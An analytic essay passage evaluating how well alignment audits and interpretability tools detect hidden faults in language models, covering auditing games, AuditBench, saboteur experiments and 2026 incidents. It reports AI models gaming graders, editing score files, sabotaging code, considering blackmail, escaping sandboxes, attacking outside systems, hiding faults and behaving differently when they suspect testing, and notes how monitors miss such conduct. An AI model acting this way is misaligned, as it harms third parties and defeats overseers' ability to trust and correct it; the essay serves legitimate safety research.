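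The chance of a false alarm also grows with the amount of text an auditor reads. Suppose an NLA wrongly reports deception in one of every 1,000 descriptions, and that its errors are independent. An auditor who reads 50 descriptions from a sound model has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. With 1,000 descriptions the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 a false alarm is practically certain. Real errors are probably not independent, and an auditor could wait for a claim to recur before acting on it. But that rule would also miss some true signals. How many can't be worked out from the method papers, because they do not measure detection and false alarm rates across a range of models.

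## Experiments with planted faults

Researchers usually study planted faults through auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the fault is. The share of attempts that succeed is the field's closest equivalent to a detection rate. Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators have run these games since early 2025, first with human teams and then with AI agents. Success rates have ranged from under 3% to three out of three, depending on the fault, the tools and what counts as finding the fault.

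### The 2025 auditing game

The game Amodei cited in his essay comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human raters. A model with this objective does whatever it predicts will score highly, even when that makes its answers worse for the user.

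Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the design on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 for their work on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and they describe the two stages of training. In the first, the model read a large body of text that included invented documents about an invented academic paper, supposedly by a group at Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The trained model had dozens of odd habits with a single motive behind them, and an auditor had to find that motive to win.

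Three of the four human teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later set of auditing tests. This confirms Amodei's remark that several teams succeeded, but it is weaker support for interpretability, because the model's training data contained the answer in plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task in earlier work relied crucially on access to that data.

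Even the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to have owed their usefulness to the training data. In a follow-up, AI agents acting as auditors could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE may work here as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. A developer can search its own training data, so this is a fair way to catch a fault, but it works only if the fault has a source that somebody could recognise in the text. Anthropic itself points out that the data behind a real fault might be extremely rare, or that the fault might not come from any specific data.

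Three of the four teams found the fault, but all four examined the same model with the same fault. The result is some evidence of how hard that fault was to find and very little evidence of how hard another would be, so it doesn't establish a detection rate of 75%.

### Agents as auditors

Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that can replay a game as often as researchers like without remembering the answer. Researchers can therefore give a tool to some agents but not others and compare how often they win.

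The first agent was an investigator with access to chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It won the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. It often stuck with an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and used a separate process to pool their findings. This raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game, and that the score may be unrepresentative despite their precautions.

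Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model, looking for anything worrying, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. This is closer to a detection rate than the investigator's score is, because it counts different faults instead of repeated attempts at one. With only ten faults, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. The agent's score also depended on a person reviewing the many suspicious-looking transcripts it produced. A commenter on Anthropic's post objected that the misses included deliberately poor research work and cheating on software tests, which the commenter considered among the most dangerous behaviours in the set. If that is right, weighting the faults by harm would lower the score.

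The third agent had an easier job because researchers told it which behaviour to build a test for. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This experiment did include models that lacked the fault, but an auditor of a new model seldom knows in advance which fault to look for.

### What NLAs added

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could win without the training data by reading the motive from the model's activations. They trained both their NLA and a new SAE on generic text that excluded the Oxford documents. The NLA began as a copy of the faulty model, so it had indirectly learned from the documents, just as an NLA for a real product would start with whatever its model had learned.

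The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the 2025 game. It had different combinations of four kinds of tool: conversation with the model, the NLA, the SAE and a search of the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports. A report counted as a win if it showed that the model had knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study.

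Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and found a description that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

This improves on the evidence from 2025, because the agents were no longer finding the answer in a file. It also isolates what one white-box tool contributed, which Amodei's example could not do. But parts of the set-up favoured the NLA. The researchers placed it just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth they used in their general evaluations, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases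 but never reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown fault in a new model would not have earlier work to show where to place the NLA.

The researchers also changed the grading. They thought the 2025 rubric gave too little credit to reports that relied on a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit that evidence. The reason is sound, and they checked the new grader against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand before settling on it for all the runs. Still, the change could only help agents with white-box tools. The auditor and the software around it were also new, so the 12% isn't directly comparable with the earlier agent's 13%.

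Searching the training data remained a strong alternative to the interpretability tools. Agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The NLA was close to a distraction for them. Agents that could also search the second-stage data did worse, apparently because they expected the fault to come from that data and looked there instead. The NLA did help that group, but the SAE helped neither the agents with full access to the training data nor those with none. It produced features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but did not reveal the idea that connected them.

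### What a 12% win rate would mean for an audit

Suppose 12% were a detection rate, and take the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 of them with a serious fault, and a false alarm rate of 5%. The audit would flag 12 of the faulty models and miss 88. It would also flag 45 of the 900 sound models and clear 855. A cleared model would have an 88 in 943 chance of a serious fault, or about 9.3%, compared with 10% before the audit. A flag would raise the chance to 21%.

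The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and the true rate for a finding this specific may well be lower. If the audit never raised a false alarm, a flag would be conclusive, but a clean result would still mean little because the chance of a fault would be 8.9%. A tool with a low detection rate can therefore be valuable when it finds something and nearly worthless for clearing a model.

Repeating the audit 18 times would find the motive about 90% of the time if the attempts failed independently. But with a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt, at least one of the 18 would also flag about 60% of sound models. Independence is also doubtful, because every attempt uses the same agent, tools and NLA. Anthropic's pooled agents of 2025, which succeeded 42% of the time, are better evidence that repetition helps. On the same assumptions, that success rate would lower a cleared model's chance of having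 a fault to about 6.4%.

The 12% win rate is the share of attempts that succeeded on one model, whereas a detection rate is the share of faulty models whose faults are found. The reasoning above treats the two as the same. A tool that always finds the fault in one of ten faulty models and never in the other nine would win 10% of the time, and more attempts would not help. A tool that finds each of the ten faults in one attempt out of ten would have the same win rate, but with repeated attempts it would eventually find them all. An experiment on one model cannot show which kind of tool an auditor has.

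The game also required auditors to find the model's motive, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong. An auditor who reported only that the model forces chocolate into recipes, asks for tips and avoids recommending doctors would have detected a problem but still lost. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours their agents uncovered. The NLA mostly helped an agent explain behaviour it could already see. The experiment therefore shows little gain in detection, which is what Amodei's 2027 goal is about.

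In other respects the game was easier than a real audit. The agents' task was to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, so they knew it was misaligned. The grader also knew the root cause. If a developer ran 100 such audits of its own model, perhaps 12 of the reports would be correct, and nobody would know which ones.

### AuditBench: 56 models instead of one

Sheshadri and colleagues dealt with the first of these problems by building many more targets. They trained versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain settings, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only users who work at Anthropic.

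The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving badly, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations, and others on 40,000 documents describing invented tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the auditor's work trivial, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The stronger one, called KTO, also penalised answers that did. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

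The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each set of tools. The success rates below are averages over all the target models.

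| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with an assistant model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with an assistant model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with an assistant model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the assistant model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are black-box methods. Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling supplies the opening words of its answer. The target had learned not to reveal its planted fault when answering questions as an assistant, and each of these methods takes it out of that role to some degree. None of them helped until a second language model generated a wide range of prompts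 for the agent.

The white-box tools did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues tried SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's activations) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, these five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

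Some tools helped with individual models. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE surfaced features for AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent topics to ask about. The agent found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The model is a favourable example, because it was one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools.

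Sheshadri and colleagues partly blame the agent for the poor results. On a model that cheated at programming tests, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this good clue, the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and never guessed the behaviour. Honesty steering could also do harm, because it often made models admit to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent spent its effort on these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it may narrow as agents improve. This is reasonable, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and their February 2026 benchmark includes neither NLAs nor the Jacobian lens. Until someone runs those tools on the 56 models, AuditBench is evidence that good prompting works better than examining a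 model's internals.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers built the target, which may be the most useful result for the 2027 goal. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. On models that had learned from transcripts and had the tougher training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so an audit could meet the "most" in Amodei's sentence on the first group but fall far short of it on the second.

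### Did anyone test sound models?

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, so success rates on them do not measure false alarms. The scoring would not work for sound models either, because the agent must submit ten guesses whatever it has seen, and would therefore report ten faults in a model that had none.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that did include models without a planted fault. The researchers trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had inside knowledge of Anthropic. These models would delete data or break code when they worked on the company's projects. Two benign models served as controls. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models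 were saboteurs.

Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. The automated agent by itself found only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman recovered it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

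Five models are too few to establish a rate. At 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing both benign models is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%. The audit also relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, so its success is not evidence that interpretability works.

Both controls behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic had released, and one, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Sheshadri and colleagues say their base model also had quirks before they added any. A control with no planted fault may still have other faults, so some apparent false alarms will be correct.

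There is slightly more evidence on single readings than on whole audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, and ran the same check on 50 sessions of ordinary coding work at Anthropic. The check flagged two sessions (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. This measures how often one kind of flag is raised in everyday use, but the rate is for single transcripts, so a whole audit of a sound model would raise a flag more often.

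The Jacobian lens needs a comparison of this kind. In a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed concepts such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a Russian-language report of July 2026. Such a sign could let auditors detect the fault without triggering it. But programmers also use fake data for legitimate reasons, so the sign's usefulness depends on how often the same words appear in a model without the sabotage training.

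### Are planted faults easier or harder to find?

There is good reason to think that planted faults are easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on a narrow task changes a small, readable part of its activations. Simple techniques can sometimes recover the subject of the training from that trace. A fault that emerges gradually over months of varied training may be spread more widely and leave a less distinct trace. Sheshadri and colleagues list this among the limitations of their benchmark.

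Models that learn a fault from documents have a further weakness, because the documents also give them words for it. The model in the 2025 game had read about reward-model bias in English before it learned to act on it, and the NLA was meant to put that knowledge back into English. A model that picked up a similar habit from rewards alone might have no concept of it to describe. AuditBench is consistent with this, since models that had learned from documents confessed more readily than those that had learned from examples, even after training not to confess.

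On the other hand, scores on resistant models may understate how well an audit would detect ordinary faults. Researchers trained most of these models to hide their faults, whereas many natural faults are not hidden. A model that flatters its users, for example, does so openly. This gives some reason for optimism about detecting "most model problems", but not about detecting deception, which worried Amodei most. Concealment that researchers train into a model with a few thousand examples may also be cruder than what a capable model would devise.

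The researchers mostly concede the point about realism. Anthropic calls the reward-model game a "toy model of misalignment" and says it reads the results cautiously. Sheshadri and colleagues reply that nobody knows which kind of training best imitates the faults of future models, so auditors should test their tools on many kinds and distrust any tool that works on only one. That advice is sound, and SAEs have so far done badly by this standard. They helped in the 2025 game when their training data included the right documents, but gave little or no help in the two later benchmarks.

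For the faults people fear most, the most important gap is the lack of a saboteur that was always subtle. All three of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs sometimes did something blatant, such as disabling a safety monitor they had been asked to repair, which a person could see by reading the right transcript. A model that only did its work slightly worse than it could would leave no such transcript. Auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents do this effectively. White-box tools might be more useful here. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a separate game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which human auditors with only black-box access could not identify the models that were underperforming on purpose.

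## Audits and incident investigations of real models

When a company audits a model before release, nobody has a list of the model's faults to check the findings against, whereas researchers in the planted-fault experiments knew which fault they had trained in. Anthropic uses interpretability in these pre-release audits and has published some of the findings, several of which explain behaviour that testers had already noticed. Amodei's 2027 goal of reliable detection also requires finding faults that nobody had noticed.

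### What auditors used the tools for

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, sometimes said it suspected it was being tested, a problem that has occupied Anthropic's auditors ever since. In one test it replied, "I think you're testing me", and asked the testers to be honest about it. Fortune (2025) reported that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but it called the remarks an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do for customers. Testers who read only the model's text will also miss any suspicions it doesn't write down.

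According to the early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with white-box tools in its alignment assessment, including activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features. The auditors also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published several of the NLA cases.

One investigation concerned a bug in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Korean or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. In one conversation that contained the word "vodka", the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", which suggests that "vodka" was not the trigger. Across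 five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned the other four. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This explanation is especially useful to a developer because it points to something the developer can fix.

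Automated behavioural tests had also shown Opus 4.6 ignoring the results of its own tools. Testers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's readings suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The readings mentioned deception only at the word where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to mislead anyone. An attribution graph also suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed the tool's 92.

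Anthropic's article on the Jacobian lens (J-lens) describes a third case from the same audit. The J-lens lists words that an internal state makes the model more likely to say. Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The J-lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values and "realistic" while it decided to make the edit. This is some evidence of intent, but anyone who checked the model's changes to the file could have caught the cheating without the J-lens.

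In all three cases, researchers could see the problem without looking inside the model, and the tools helped them understand it. Neither account suggests that the readings delayed the release of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes a model that the company held back. Zvi's *Claude Mythos* explains that Anthropic did so because the model was so good at finding unknown software flaws that a public release would have helped attackers. Anthropic could establish that ability by testing the model, without examining its internals.

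According to jc-aiwiki, an anonymous wiki that summarises the model's system card, Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its internal agentic tools for 24 hours while staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments. The wiki also reports that in roughly 29% of conversations in the main behavioural tests, white-box analysis found internal signs of suspicion about being tested that the model did not put in writing. This is not comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which counted written remarks. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* adds that Anthropic then suppressed these internal signs to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

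The NLA also turned up a small deception during Mythos Preview's training. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code, but it used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's descriptions referred to a presumed grader and treated the line as a trick to mislead it, although the model had written nothing about a grader or a trick.

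Anthropic did change Mythos Preview's training because of similar behaviour, but the evidence came from the model's text. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. An attentive reader of those comments could have noticed this. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version and changed the training tasks. This is the clearest published case of a finding that changed a model.

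### Unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6

On one question, whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, the NLA did find signs that the model's text did not show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 16 evaluations from Anthropic's system cards, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and asked another model whether the description referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the model as aware of the test in that transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. A separate grader looked for suspicions in the model's own words.

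The NLA found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never stated a suspicion. It stated one in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, a version of the blackmail test described below. In one run of that test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer. The reasons it gave did not mention a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

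An evaluation slightly above the 5% line may not differ from ordinary use. The same check had flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but with only 50 sessions, the true rate in ordinary use could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. On the other hand, the real background rate may be lower than 4%, because the two flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, where a mention of testing was hardly an error. The researchers got better evidence by rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11.

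The blackmail test also revealed a weakness in the NLA. Its descriptions indicated awareness of being tested less often than the model's own responses did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, so they often missed the passage where the model wrote that it suspected a test. But the NLA's descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens next to such a passage. These misses matter because a written suspicion is one of the few things an auditor can use to check an internal reading of a real model.

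Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might also have found the rest, as might asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test. They prefer the NLA to asking the model because a deceptive model could lie, and because a model that rereads the whole transcript may draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time.

Outside research supports the worry about relying on a model's words. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write a certain kind of code annotation more often when the setting looked like a test. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. A 7% gap remained between its behaviour in test-like and ordinary settings, and in a smaller model the gap was 65%. A monitor that searched the reasoning for mentions of tests would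 have flagged neither model.

A model can recognise a test without doing anything wrong. If it identifies a benchmark of programming problems, as Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to, it may simply solve the problems. An auditor needs to know whether the model would have behaved differently if it hadn't recognised the test, and Anthropic's researchers tried to find this out with Sonnet 4.5.

### The blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5

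In the test, the model acts as an email assistant. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down, which gives it a motive and a means for blackmail. Some earlier Claude models made the threat, but Sonnet 4.5 made no attempts in 180 runs, according to Lena Park of the news site Forkast.

The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. It also showed "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. The model had apparently detected the opportunity for blackmail as well as the signs that the scenario was staged.

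To see which of the two governed the model's behaviour, the researchers switched off the J-lens patterns for words that suggest a staged situation, including "scenario", "benchmark", "simulation" and "mock", and ran the test again. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Zvi's *No Space Like J-Space*. The model now threatened blackmail in some runs. Anthropic concluded that its earlier restraint may have depended partly on knowing that the situation was a test.

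In 71% of runs, the model stated its suspicion in its reasoning, so auditors could discover it without the J-lens. They needed the J-lens to remove the suspicion without changing the emails. A tester with black-box methods can only rewrite the scenario to be more convincing, which changes other things the model might respond to.

Some of the added blackmail may be a side effect of the intervention. In a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage code, the word "fake" in the J-lens seemed to reflect dishonesty. Switching off "fake" in Sonnet 4.5 might therefore weaken the model's representation of an act as dishonest, as well as its representation of the scene as staged. The result is still a good reason to distrust the original score. Zero attempts in 180 runs would normally put the true rate below about 2%, with 95% confidence, but here that limit applies only to situations that the model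 recognises as staged about as often as it recognised this one.

Anthropic published the experiment in July 2026, too late to affect the release of Sonnet 4.5. Fortune had reported nine months earlier that the model often pointed out when it was being tested.

### The incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In September it added a fourth and published a longer alignment assessment. The same outside partner had built all the tests. In each one, the model was told to break into a simulated target and retrieve a piece of secret information. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models entered systems belonging to organisations with no part in the exercise. In the case that worries Anthropic most,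 Claude Mythos 5 also published malicious software that outside machines installed.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute found that the model took unauthorised actions but did not escape its sandbox, and that no real-world harm resulted.

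Anthropic found the four incidents itself, outside any audit. In July, after OpenAI's disclosure of an incident involving its own models prompted a review, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Staff found the fourth, which dated from January, in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious. Anthropic wrote in its first report that the two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not detected the activity.

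When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The September assessment says that pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", but that earlier system cards had described milder forms of both failings it found. It calls the first biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The second is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. For example, Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, had talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials.

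So the auditors had seen both kinds of fault but badly underestimated how severe both could get. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how bad its behaviour can get, so I think it is better to weight faults by the harm they do and call this a miss than to count kinds of fault and call it a detection.

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed. The audits of Mythos 5 had not prompted that change.

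Part of the explanation is that Anthropic had never given its models a cyber exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since built one, along with tests for sandbox escape and biased reasoning. The results show how much an auditor's verdict depends on the choice of test.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the cyber exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox | Average biased-reasoning score (1 is best, 10 worst) |
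|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | about 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | about 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | about 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | about 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | about 1.6 |

In the cyber exercise, Mythos 5 is far worse than every other model in the table. On the biased-reasoning test, its average is slightly better than those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but worse than Mythos Preview's average of about 2.4. Anthropic wrote that test after the incidents and found Mythos 5's biased reasoning especially concerning, yet an auditor who had run only that test before the release would have seen a slight improvement over Opus 4.8. The figures are rough, as Anthropic warns, because the automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and a model may correctly conclude that it is in a simulation.

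### What interpretability added to the investigation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they had reached was simulated, and the company accepted that they believed this. By September, it regretted making such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

Most of the evidence that led to the revised conclusion came from black-box experiments. When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 one tool output each, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Investigators also replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, this time with added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged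 that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the attack on the real system only when the output included a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet.

The investigators used interpretability tools to check whether the model had unstated doubts that the environment was simulated. They used NLAs and the newer template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. With the T-lens, they found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions where Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the NLA output suggested it was real.

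Treating the 19% as hidden doubt would require knowing how often an NLA produces the same words when a model has no doubts, and NLA descriptions can contain fabricated claims. A description that mentions a real payment page might only reflect that the page looked like one. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with another result. The NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (about 4%), but in those answers the model was arguing that its situation was simulated, so "building a justification for continuing" could simply describe the text.

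An unreleased research model involved in another of the incidents provided a comparison. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but then carried on with its task in 210 of those. The NLA showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. On this question, though, the model said no and did not carry on in only 15 answers, and a sign that appears in 10 of 210 answers would be absent from 15 nearly half the time by chance. A meaningful comparison would need many more answers in which the model stopped.

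Anthropic regards the white-box results on Mythos 5 as inconclusive by themselves and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Its investigators relied most on the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Conditions also favoured the white-box tools, since the investigators already knew which transcripts mattered, where the harmful actions were and what question to ask, none of which an auditor would know before release.

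The assessment's section on monitors contains a better argument for looking inside models. Anthropic runs an automated monitor, itself a Claude model, over transcripts of internal use to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. When investigators tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can repeat its errors. The remedy in this case was simple and did not require looking inside the model. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half the actions.

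The investigators found no single cause for the biased reasoning, whereas the foreign-language bug in Opus 4.6 had one. They could rule out that training had steadily rewarded it, because mild forms appeared in about 2 to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes and did not become more common. The most informative evidence on causes came from an experiment described in the August post. Anthropic took 80 real training tasks that it knew were open to cheating and trained a model on them. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to a degree that Anthropic's released models did not.

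All these conclusions in the September assessment are Anthropic's own, with no outside verdict on the models' motives or the white-box readings. When Anthropic published them, it had just signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently for eight weeks, with the option of an extension. METR was to have access to transcripts beyond those of the incidents and to employees, who would be free to share confidential information.

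### The audit of Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did much better on sandbox tests than earlier versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

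Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. It is unclear whether this suspicion makes its test scores look better or worse. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better in the blackmail test because it recognised the test, but in the cyber exercises, models took severely harmful actions only after deciding that some part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5.2 could be more dangerous in real use than the 3.1% suggests if it holds back in a sandbox because it thinks someone is watching, or safer if it is careless there because it thinks nothing is real. Testers could try to find out which is happening by switching off the suspicion and repeating the scenarios, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5.

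Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down, so reading its reasoning will help less than it used to. Zvi notes in his review of the system card that Anthropic argues the risk is low by describing what has changed since the previous assessment. The model's stronger covert capabilities weaken the first claim in that argument, and advances in capability weaken two others, but Anthropic considers its conclusion overdetermined, meaning that the remaining evidence would still support it. Zvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but he fears that a company which assesses only the change from one model to the next can dismiss each small deterioration until the original argument no longer holds.

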